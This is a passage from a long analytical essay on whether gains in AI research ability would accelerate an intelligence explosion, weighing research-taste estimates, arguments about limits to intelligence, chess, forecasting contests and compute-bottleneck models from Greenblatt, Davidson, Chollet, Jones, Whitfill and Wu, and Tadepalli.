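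Lifland changed his estimates because of a then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, probably Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with a score that anyone can check. AI systems have done worse on tasks without such a score. Anthropic showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. A forecast that uses one number for taste has to average over these two kinds of task.

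The revision also allowed for the time a company needs to retrain a model before benefiting from better algorithms. This adjustment, which doesn't depend on human differences, made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

### Greenblatt's rule

In June 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead started with a gain in effective compute and asked what a company could do with it. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he guessed that a tenfold gain could give a company 3 times as many copies of its AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. For example, an AI as good as the world's thousandth-best software engineer would become as good as the fiftieth-best.

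An AI that is already the best can't move up the ranking, so Greenblatt suggests ranking it against a larger, imagined population. On this measure, being ten times better than first place means being the best among ten Earths' worth of people.

A 20-fold improvement in rank corresponds to fewer SDs higher up the bell curve, because each additional SD shrinks the share of people above that level by a larger factor. The last column below uses the AI Futures Model's factor of 1.53 per SD.

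| Rank before | Rank after | Gain in SDs | Gain in taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 | 1.7-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.8 | 1.4-fold |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 million | 0.6 | 1.3-fold |

These gains come on top of the extra copies and speed, which together give the company 3.75 times as much labour.

Greenblatt thinks the rank rule may be about right near the top of the human range but too pessimistic beyond it. In Go, for example, he expects that the best program anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. He therefore prefers a version in which each tenfold gain adds about 1.2 SDs, however capable the AI already is.

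The choice of rule matters more than the modest difference between 0.8 and 1.2 suggests. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold, or six tenfold gains, in the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research. For an AI that starts out ranked tenth in a field of 2 million people, the rank rule adds about 3 SDs over that year and the SD rule adds 7.2. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.53, taste improves 3.5-fold under the rank rule and 21-fold under the SD rule.

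He derives the 1.2 SDs partly from exams that people also take. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored on average about 1 SD higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, though the gap was 0.5 SDs on the SAT and 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. In competitive programming and a high-school mathematics contest, each of three successive OpenAI reasoning models also scored about 1 SD higher than the one before. Other comparisons gave larger figures, including 2 to 6 SDs from the relation between brain size and IQ, which he gives less weight.

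The exams compare an AI with everyone who takes them, but the rule is about professionals within one field. Greenblatt acknowledges that this mixes two kinds of SD but thinks other sources of error matter more. He also warns that returns could diminish sharply just beyond the human range, even though they don't appear to do so within it.

### Davidson's two figures

Tom Davidson converts an increase in researchers' productivity into an equivalent number of extra researchers. If raising productivity by one SD helps progress as much as tripling the number of researchers, and tripling makes progress 1.5 times as fast, then he assumes that every further SD also makes it 1.5 times as fast. He concedes that it may be impossible to replace a genius with any number of average researchers. But his method only needs the conversion to hold for a small step at the average level, and the returns to later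 steps to stay constant.

In an online discussion of his model, Davidson calculated that, under his preferred settings, ten times as much effective training compute makes research go 4 times as fast. He then used the AI 2027 survey and Greenblatt's rule for a second calculation, and got 2.2 times. He had first got 1.5 for the second calculation, but a reader pointed out that he had used the figure for improving a real company (2.5) instead of the one for a company of median researchers (6.25).

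The 2.2 can be reproduced by treating the move from the median to the best of a thousand as a thousandfold rise in rank. A 20-fold rise then covers 43 per cent of that distance on a logarithmic scale, and raising the survey's 6.25-fold gap to the power 0.43 gives 2.2. This method assumes that each tenfold rise in rank has the same effect, rather than each SD. At 1.8 per SD, the rate that 6.25 implies, the same 20-fold rise starting from 1 in 1,000 would give only 1.6. The figure would be higher than 2.2 if the company put the whole gain into better researchers, because under Greenblatt's rule some of it goes to copies and speed.

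These differences compound quickly. The table extends each figure over the six tenfold gains that Greenblatt expects in a year, assuming the figure stays constant.

| Source of the figure | What improves | Per tenfold effective compute | After six tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's SD rule at 1.53 per SD | Research taste | 1.7 | 21 |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's December settings | Research taste | 1.8 | 31 |
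| Davidson, from the survey and the rank rule | Pace of research | 2.2 | 110 |
| Davidson, from his own settings | Pace of research | 4 | 4,100 |

The first three rows all rely on surveys of people who know AI researchers, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Davidson's 4 rests more on his judgment of how far better models have raised researchers' productivity in general. It is nearly twice the survey-based figure, a difference that compounds to almost fortyfold after six steps.

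### Comparing these slopes with the gifted cohorts

The forecasts' slopes look much like those from studies of gifted people.

| Evidence | What rises | Whose SD | Factor per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMPY's wider comparisons and Finnish conscripts | Chance of holding a patent | General ability in the population | about 2 |
| Eight friends, all research skills | Speed of a company's research | Research skill among its staff | 1.8 |
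| Eight friends, taste only | Speed of a company's research | Research taste among its staff | 1.5 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Value of the experiments chosen | Research taste among its staff | 1.5 |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Value of the experiments chosen | Research taste among its staff | 1.6 |

The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because the third column mixes two units. Ability varies much less among an AI company's staff than in the population. If it varied as little as it does among people above IQ 120, an SD of ability at the company would be about 6 IQ points, compared with 15 in the population, so one population SD would equal about 2.5 company SDs.

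Taste also reflects experience and inside knowledge, so if taste and ability correlate at 0.3 to 0.5, as assumed earlier, the factor per company SD of ability alone is only 1.14 to 1.24. A population SD equals 2.5 company SDs, so this compounds to a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 per population SD.

Once converted, the survey-based slopes are somewhat flatter than the factor of 2 for patents, as expected, since rare outcomes like patents exaggerate differences in output. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, but the conversion relies on guesses about the correlation and the spread of ability, so neither tightly constrains the other.

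The same conversion explains why Greenblatt's mixing of units may barely change his result. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 population SDs of ability, it adds 3 company SDs, which give a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 at the converted slope. Applying his factor of 1.53 per SD directly to 1.2 SDs gives 1.7. He understates the number of SDs and overstates the value of each, and the two errors roughly cancel.

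Which slope applies to AI systems depends on what improves when a developer trains a better one. If more effective compute improves judgement, knowledge and persistence together, the AI gains everything that distinguishes the best researcher from the median, and the surveys' slopes apply. If it mainly improves the kind of ability that exams measure, while experience of large training runs has to come from somewhere else, the lower slope applies. In the forecast for AI 2027, an AI six company SDs above the best researcher in ability alone would then do research 2 to 3 times as fast as one that matched the best researcher, instead of 10 times as fast, and the multiplier would rise from 25 to between 50 and 80.

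## Whether ability pays off beyond the human range

The AI 2027 forecast extends a slope measured among a company's staff to an AI six SDs above the best of them. Data on people can't test that extrapolation. SDs of ability come from ranking people, so "six SDs above the best" means nothing until someone ties it to what the system can do. The slope can't continue far past the best people on tasks where they are already close to a limit. Machines now beat the best people at enough tasks to partly show which tasks those are.

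### Chollet's limits

François Chollet's 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion argues that if brain quality were the main factor in solving problems, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. In practice, he says, they don't. Yudkowsky's point-by-point answer, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quotes Chollet's explanation that the environment limits what minds can do. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet thinks most human intelligence is in civilisation's books and tools, so a better brain alone would change little.

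The ordinary lives of most very able people are weak evidence of a limit. Suppose an average adult has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a major problem, and the chance doubles with each SD of ability, which is roughly the slope in the wider studies of patents. Someone with an IQ of 160 would then have a chance of about 1 in 60,000. About 250,000 people alive today have an IQ that high, so around four of them would solve a major problem and the rest would live much as Chollet describes. If the slope continued for another six SDs, the chance would rise to about 1 in 1,000, but the lives of those 250,000 people can't show whether it does continue.

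His point about the child born 10,000 years ago is stronger. Brains have changed little since then while output has grown enormously, so ability is useful only when people have the knowledge and equipment to apply it. But the return to ability can therefore rise as knowledge and equipment improve.

In March 2026 posts quoted in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Chollet argued that intelligence is a "conversion ratio", a measure of efficiency with an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where any improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He grants that clever people are not quite at the bound and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

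Even if Chollet is right about the bound, small gains near it can matter a lot in long projects. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task without error 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the figure is 90 per cent. For a 1,000-step task, the same improvement raises the chance from 1 in 23,000 to 37 per cent. Researchers can often go back and fix mistakes, so the real gains would be smaller, but someone who is nearly perfect at each step can still be far from the limit of what they could achieve.

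### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the task itself often limits performance. Some events are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would make what they call irreducible errors. They think that trained people are already near this limit at many tasks, and that AI can far surpass people at relatively few. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides named after the pair's 2025 essay, Narayanan says that people are limited by computation in chess, by the task itself in writing, and by a lack of knowledge in medical research. More intelligence helps most with computational limits, and he says that most tasks aren't like chess.

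They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

Smith adds that some systems are chaotic. A tiny error in measuring their present state grows into a huge error in predicting their future, so a better mind would gain little without far better measurements.

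### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replies that people differ too little to show where the limits of intelligence are. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a complex mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly favour any one gene for its part in the ability. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal. Einstein's brain must have had the same parts as everyone else's, and it was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster.

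On this view, the gap between Einstein and an average physicist came from small variations on one design, whereas AI developers can change the design and multiply the computing power. This is a good reason not to infer a ceiling from human variation. It is a weaker reason to think that returns continue beyond the human range, because small differences between brains may have large effects only when combined with years of training and good timing.

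*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses evolution as evidence from outside the human range. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges brains only while the extra tissue leads to more surviving offspring overall. The brains of human ancestors kept growing over the past few million years. Yudkowsky infers that extra brain tissue became more valuable over that time, presumably because improved neural "software" made better use of it.

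That inference assumes that brain tissue stayed about equally hard to sustain, but better food would have made it easier. It also concerns the value of extra tissue as the software improved, so returns to size could still diminish for any given software. And evolution selects for reproductive success, not discoveries. The growth of human brains is therefore evidence that better software and more hardware strengthen each other, but it can't be used to estimate the slope of returns for research.

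Yudkowsky's simplest argument is that anyone who uses the cleverest humans to infer a limit on what intelligence can achieve should explain why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to chimpanzees. Applied to chimpanzees, it would wrongly rule out a Moon landing, because even the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets.

### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* measures chess engines' lead since then by the handicap that gives a top human an even game. That handicap was one pawn in 1997 and is about 2.4 pawns now. The engines are taking somewhat longer to gain the third pawn than they took to gain the first two.

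The essay treats one pawn as roughly the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. There are about 2,000 grandmasters, so this gap is comparable to the one between the best and the median of a company's thousand researchers. AI 2027's superintelligent researcher is twice that gap above the best human. Chess engines have reached such a lead, which shows that it is possible in a game with fixed rules, but they took up to 29 years to build it, whereas AI 2027 allows about four months.

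Chess may also be close to its limit. Scott Alexander reports that Anthropic's Fable model estimates perfect play to be worth only three to five pawns against grandmasters, though its explanation didn't make sense to him. Second Thoughts points out that after vast amounts of analysis, computers choose mostly the same openings that people have used for decades. At multiplying large numbers, by contrast, machines beat people by an astronomical factor. Second Thoughts says the gap is smaller in chess because the game depends partly on recognising strategic patterns, which human brains do fairly well.

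The Global Priorities Institute found that exponential gains in hardware brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. Whether that shows steeply diminishing returns depends on whether one cares about rating points or the odds of winning, because ratings are on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one at any level. If each doubling of computing power added 50 points, it would multiply the odds of winning by about 1.3, and ten doublings would turn an even match into one where the stronger side scored about 95 per cent. Neither rating points nor odds measure how much research a better mind would do.

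Go programs improved much faster than chess programs had. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2017 the company reported that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had learned the game in three days by playing against itself, without any human games, and had beaten the 2016 version by 100 games to none. That score implies a lead of at least 600 rating points with 95 per cent confidence. Yudkowsky cited this result against Chollet because no human could have reinvented centuries of Go knowledge alone. The result shows that a machine can do without civilisation's accumulated experience when it can generate its own, which is easy in Go because the rules fully determine who wins.

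In 1999, Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of players, who agreed on each move in an online forum with advice from four strong young players. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that adding minds is a poor substitute for improving one, at least when the minds can exchange ideas only through speech and writing. The game is relevant to whether more copies of an AI could substitute for a better one, though AI copies may coordinate better than people do.

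### Two famous problems in mathematics

According to Patel, AI systems solved hundreds of important problems in mathematics and computer science in 2026. He gives the example of an AI that took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Before 2026, one could argue that machines surpassed people only at games and calculation.

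The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is another of the seven. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's AI, Claude. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, reports that the proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

These proofs are strong evidence that the best mathematicians were far from the limit of what anyone could prove. It is less clear how far the problems were beyond human reach. AI Forecast Ledger also reports that, on the same day, people working without AI announced their own proof of the more general version. If that proof holds up, the Riemann hypothesis was within human reach, and the AI's advantage was mainly speed.

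The proofs also don't show how much of the advantage came from better ideas. Patel credits current systems with incredible persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from different fields. Chollet could reply that the machines lack human limits on time and memory and needn't be more intelligent to do this. In forecasting the feedback loop, research output counts whatever produced it, but we can't use an advantage due to speed and memory to estimate how much each further SD of ability would add.

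### Persuasion

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 with personalisation was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates.

That counts against the idea that people are near the limit of persuasion, though it doesn't show whether AI would beat the most persuasive people. According to the critique, this is a sign that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is already failing. But their prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, which is very different from winning a debate.

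### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest prediction was about forecasting, and so far it has held, but only narrowly. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between AI systems, which it calls bots, and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average number of points per question by which a team of leading bots trailed a team of professionals.

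| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either side could really have been several points better. In the individual rankings, the professionals still took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

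Other comparisons also suggest rough parity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison and said that language models had not equalled its forecasters in a small sample of client work. It also cited professional forecasters' large lead in Metaculus' contests, which has since almost vanished. In August, a bot was leading the 2026 Summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to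 people and bots, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

The bots' scores should level off near the professionals' if irreducible error limits both, but should pass them and keep improving if people are far from the limit. Alexander gives the second outcome a probability of about 70 per cent. The computer scientist Daniel Reeves argues for the first. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent at forecasting sports results and cinema takings. Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately keep matches close. The improvement over always guessing 50 per cent is about three times as large for professionals on Metaculus' mostly geopolitical questions as for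 prediction markets on sport.

Alexander also estimates how good AI could get at forecasting, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. Assuming that AI improves on the best people by as much as past advances improved on what came before, he gets limits between 56 and 85. The highest figure assumes that people are as far from perfect forecasting as they are from perfect chess. If a prediction market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that then happened, these systems would on average have given it between 54 and 62 per cent. The analogies are loose, but even the most generous implies a modest gain in accuracy. AI could therefore surpass people, as he expects, even if much forecasting error is irreducible.

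People are probably not near the limit of forecasting ability on at least one subject, AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance of an AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and an AI did solve one. A single miss is weak evidence, but the paper adds that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

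### Where answers are cheap to check

The lead of AI systems is largest where someone can check an answer quickly and cheaply.

| Task | How to check an answer | Best AI compared with the best people, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Recalculate it | Astronomically better |
| Chess and Go | Play the game to the end | Far better |
| Proving a stated theorem | Run a proof checker, a program that tests every step | Better on some famous problems |
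| Persuasion | Survey people before and after | Ahead of people in most debates in a 2025 test; lead over the best people unclear |
| Forecasting world events | Wait, often for months | About level |
| Forecasting what would follow if something else happened | Often impossible, because the condition may never occur | Worse, in experts' opinion |
| Choosing between AI safety proposals | Ask experienced researchers, who often disagree | Worse |

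Easy checking helps in two ways. It gives developers a signal to train on, such as the results of AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. It also lets a system make many attempts and keep only one that works. If an AI finds a correct proof once in a thousand tries on average, then with a proof checker it will almost certainly have a verified proof within 5,000 tries. Without a checker, someone would have to pick out the correct proof from 999 wrong ones, which may be harder than writing it.

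AI may therefore lack a lead at the bottom of the table either because people are already near the limit there, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or because developers have no good signal to train on. Better training could overcome only the second obstacle. AI's recent gains in forecasting, where feedback is slow but does arrive, suggest that at least some of the earlier human lead came from AI's lack of training. They can't show what will happen once AI is well ahead of the professionals, because it isn't yet.

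Windows on Theory, a computer science blog, also argues that superior information processing helps much more in some jobs than in others, so an AI would make a far better chess player than kindergarten teacher. It expresses doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would obviously beat one with a human chief executive and AI advisers.

### Will AI research follow mathematics?

Patel thinks AI research belongs near the top of the table, which is partly why he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But he replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability, and he expects that ability to matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new concept more than a long list of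 settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want algorithms that train better models more cheaply, and a trick that works is valuable to them even if nobody understands it. Trying thousands of small ideas would therefore be much more productive in AI research than in mathematics.

His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Several groups had already used attention, its central mechanism, to pass information across long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the field missed a large gain available from known parts, and a tireless system with wide knowledge might find others like it. The example may make the argument look stronger than it is, since it is much easier to see which parts to combine once someone has combined them.

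The main objection is that AI research has no equivalent of the proof checker, which settles whether a proof is correct. A training trick that raises a small model's score may do so by chance or by exploiting a flaw in the test, and it may stop working in a larger model. Finding out can take a full-scale training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks. A company can't test 5,000 ideas that way, so it still needs someone to judge which few to try at scale. Even Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that making AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast might speed up progress only 50-fold, because they would have to make do with smaller experiments.

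Other judgements take even longer to check. Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos 3Blue1Brown, discussed with Patel how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Patel can answer that deep learning advanced for about 15 years without much new theory. But the field needed people to decide which lines of work deserved most of the computing power, and it is harder to train an AI to make such decisions because each takes months to prove right or wrong.

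Patel's analogy is therefore most convincing for work that can be scored quickly and reliably, such as making a program run faster on the same chips or improving a small model within a fixed budget. It is less convincing for choosing a company's research direction, where the surveys of AI researchers suggest the best people may have their largest lead.

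## How far better researchers help when experiments are limited

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on what AI could do for the world, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei applies an idea from economics to intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little if it has run out of planes. Amodei wants people to ask, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence.

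Amodei lists data, human cooperation and time among the things that might run short. Time is on the list because cells and animals grow at their own speed. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He expects intelligence to gradually find ways around each shortage.

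He is more optimistic about the basic tools of biology, such as gene editing, and thinks that many more talented researchers could speed up their discovery tenfold or more. A few people make most of these discoveries, often several each, and many of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because repeated success can also come from cumulative advantage, and the 25-year delay may have happened because too few people were looking, in which case more ordinary researchers could have shortened it too.

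### A fast step that waits for a slow one

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones turned Amodei's question into a model. In his model, machines do some research tasks, people do the rest, and the slowest tasks hold back the whole project.

Suppose each of a laboratory's projects takes nine months, three of machine work and six of human work, and that a third of the budget goes to machines and the rest to people. If the machines became infinitely fast, a project would take six months, so the laboratory would work 1.5 times as fast. It could then use the machine budget to hire 50% more people, which would cut the human work to four months. Projects would now finish 2.25 times as fast as they did originally, and no further improvement in the machines would help.

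Jones gets the same limit of 2.25 for research in which machines account for a third of spending, roughly the share of American research spending that doesn't go to staff. Much of that share pays for buildings, microscopes and materials. If AI can replace only half of it, the limit falls to 1.44.

The limit rises quickly if AI also takes over tasks that people do now.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
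|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

These figures are for an AI that is infinitely good at every task it does. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

They also depend on how strongly slow tasks hold back fast ones. Jones takes his value from an earlier study, which estimated it for hundreds of fields from how the output of research teams varied with their members. That study is indirect evidence because it didn't vary the power of the machines. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match.

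In AI research, by contrast, thinking speeds up while experiments wait for chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, a company can't spend the money it saves on thinking to make experiments faster. A company whose projects are one-third thinking could then work at most 1.5 times as fast, and one whose projects are four-fifths thinking at most five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar allowance in the AI 2027 forecast, cutting a thirtyfold gain in thinking speed to about sevenfold.

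These limits apply to the speed of thinking. Better taste also helps with experiments, the slow step, because the researcher learns more from each one.

### The returns to research effort

Most models of the feedback loop use an equation that Charles Jones, a different economist, published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, E is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, so if λ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves.

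The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of effort. In Forethought's hypothetical example, r is about 0.6 if each doubling of quality takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it takes 1.5 times as many.

The table assumes that AI systems do all the research and that each doubling of software quality doubles the effective number of researchers. It also assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress that Chan and colleagues use.

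| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4 | about 11 years |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | just under 4 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | about 17 months |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each doubling then adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and it fades when r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r ranging from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Using the averages of the underlying exponents, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

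These estimates are uncertain, and their intervals together run from about 0.4 to 3.2. They come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so some gains attributed to software may have needed more computing power, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

Ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version found that research effort must double every 13 years to keep economic growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

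But r can be above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find. Chip density doubled about every two years, so over roughly four decades it doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled a little over four times. That makes r nearly 5. For the whole economy, doubling research every 13 years means raising it by about 5.3 per cent a year. If productivity grows by 1.8 per cent a year, r is only about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a feedback loop would accelerate with an r of nearly 5 and fade with an r of about 0.3.

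The value for chips is probably too high for a loop that runs on labour alone. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people.

### Can thinking replace computing?

The calculation of r assumes that extra researchers can keep making progress with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this using data from 2014 to 2024 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and staff as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace one with the other should shift strongly towards whichever has become cheaper.

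Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, while below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress. If the elasticity for AI research is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If it is below 1, the loop accelerates only if ideas get easier to find, in which case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

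Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. The first measured raw computing power and found an elasticity of 2.58. Computing became much cheaper and companies bought far more of it per employee, so computing power and researchers look like good substitutes. The second counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not replace experiments with people. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that no number of researchers could make up for a missing experiment.

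Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can, raw computing power is the better measure, because cheaper chips let them learn more for the same money. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, each useful experiment has become more expensive, because models grew faster than the price of computing fell.

The data can't settle this. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no better figures, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, the ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They also treat all researchers as equally good, so neither elasticity directly measures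 what better researchers could do.

Better researchers might need fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that people can make up for limited computing by designing and choosing experiments more carefully. If a company has enough computing power for three near-frontier experiments a month, and a researcher can predict their results from models a hundredth of the size, the company can run 300 of the smaller experiments instead. This skill affects whether the loop accelerates only if it keeps improving. If each generation of AI predicts better than the last, the number of useful experiments keeps growing even though the number of chips does not.

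Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. It is unclear how far this can go, because experiments below a certain size may be uninformative.

A thought experiment also counts against a hard limit. A company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff thought ten times as slowly and whose best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, would surely make much slower progress. If researchers faster and better than today's would add almost nothing, it would be a coincidence that today's staff are exactly at the point where the returns run out. But the imaginary company would have more chips than its researchers could use, whereas researchers at real AI companies keep asking for more, so real companies may already be closer to the limit than the thought experiment suggests.

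### Many weak researchers or one strong one

The standard equation treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the overall pace, as in Benjamin Jones's model, while if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and each has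 its own version of r that must exceed 1.

Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, which together imply that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort.

The share of research tasks that AI can do is harder to observe. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half its attempts. This time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculated from the mix of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could still do. He attributed 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. After allowing for how much the remaining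 human tasks hold back the others, he estimated capability returns of 3.45.

He then ran 200,000 simulations in which the inputs varied across the range of published estimates.

| | Main estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | – | 49% |

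Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on whether the model is right. His more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. Efficiency is also what researchers know least about. Estimates of its growth from his four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year on a logarithmic scale, and the lowest on its own would imply returns of about 0.1. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a simulation ends in an explosion.

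The high capability figure describes how quickly AI takes over work that people can already do, so it is no evidence about ability beyond the human range. The model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, so an AI that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as doing that task more cheaply. Ranking tasks by length may also miss what makes judgement difficult, since an expert might need only an afternoon to decide which of two projects to fund. Tadepalli acknowledges that he leaves out superhuman research taste and the computing power that experiments need.

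### How long each round takes

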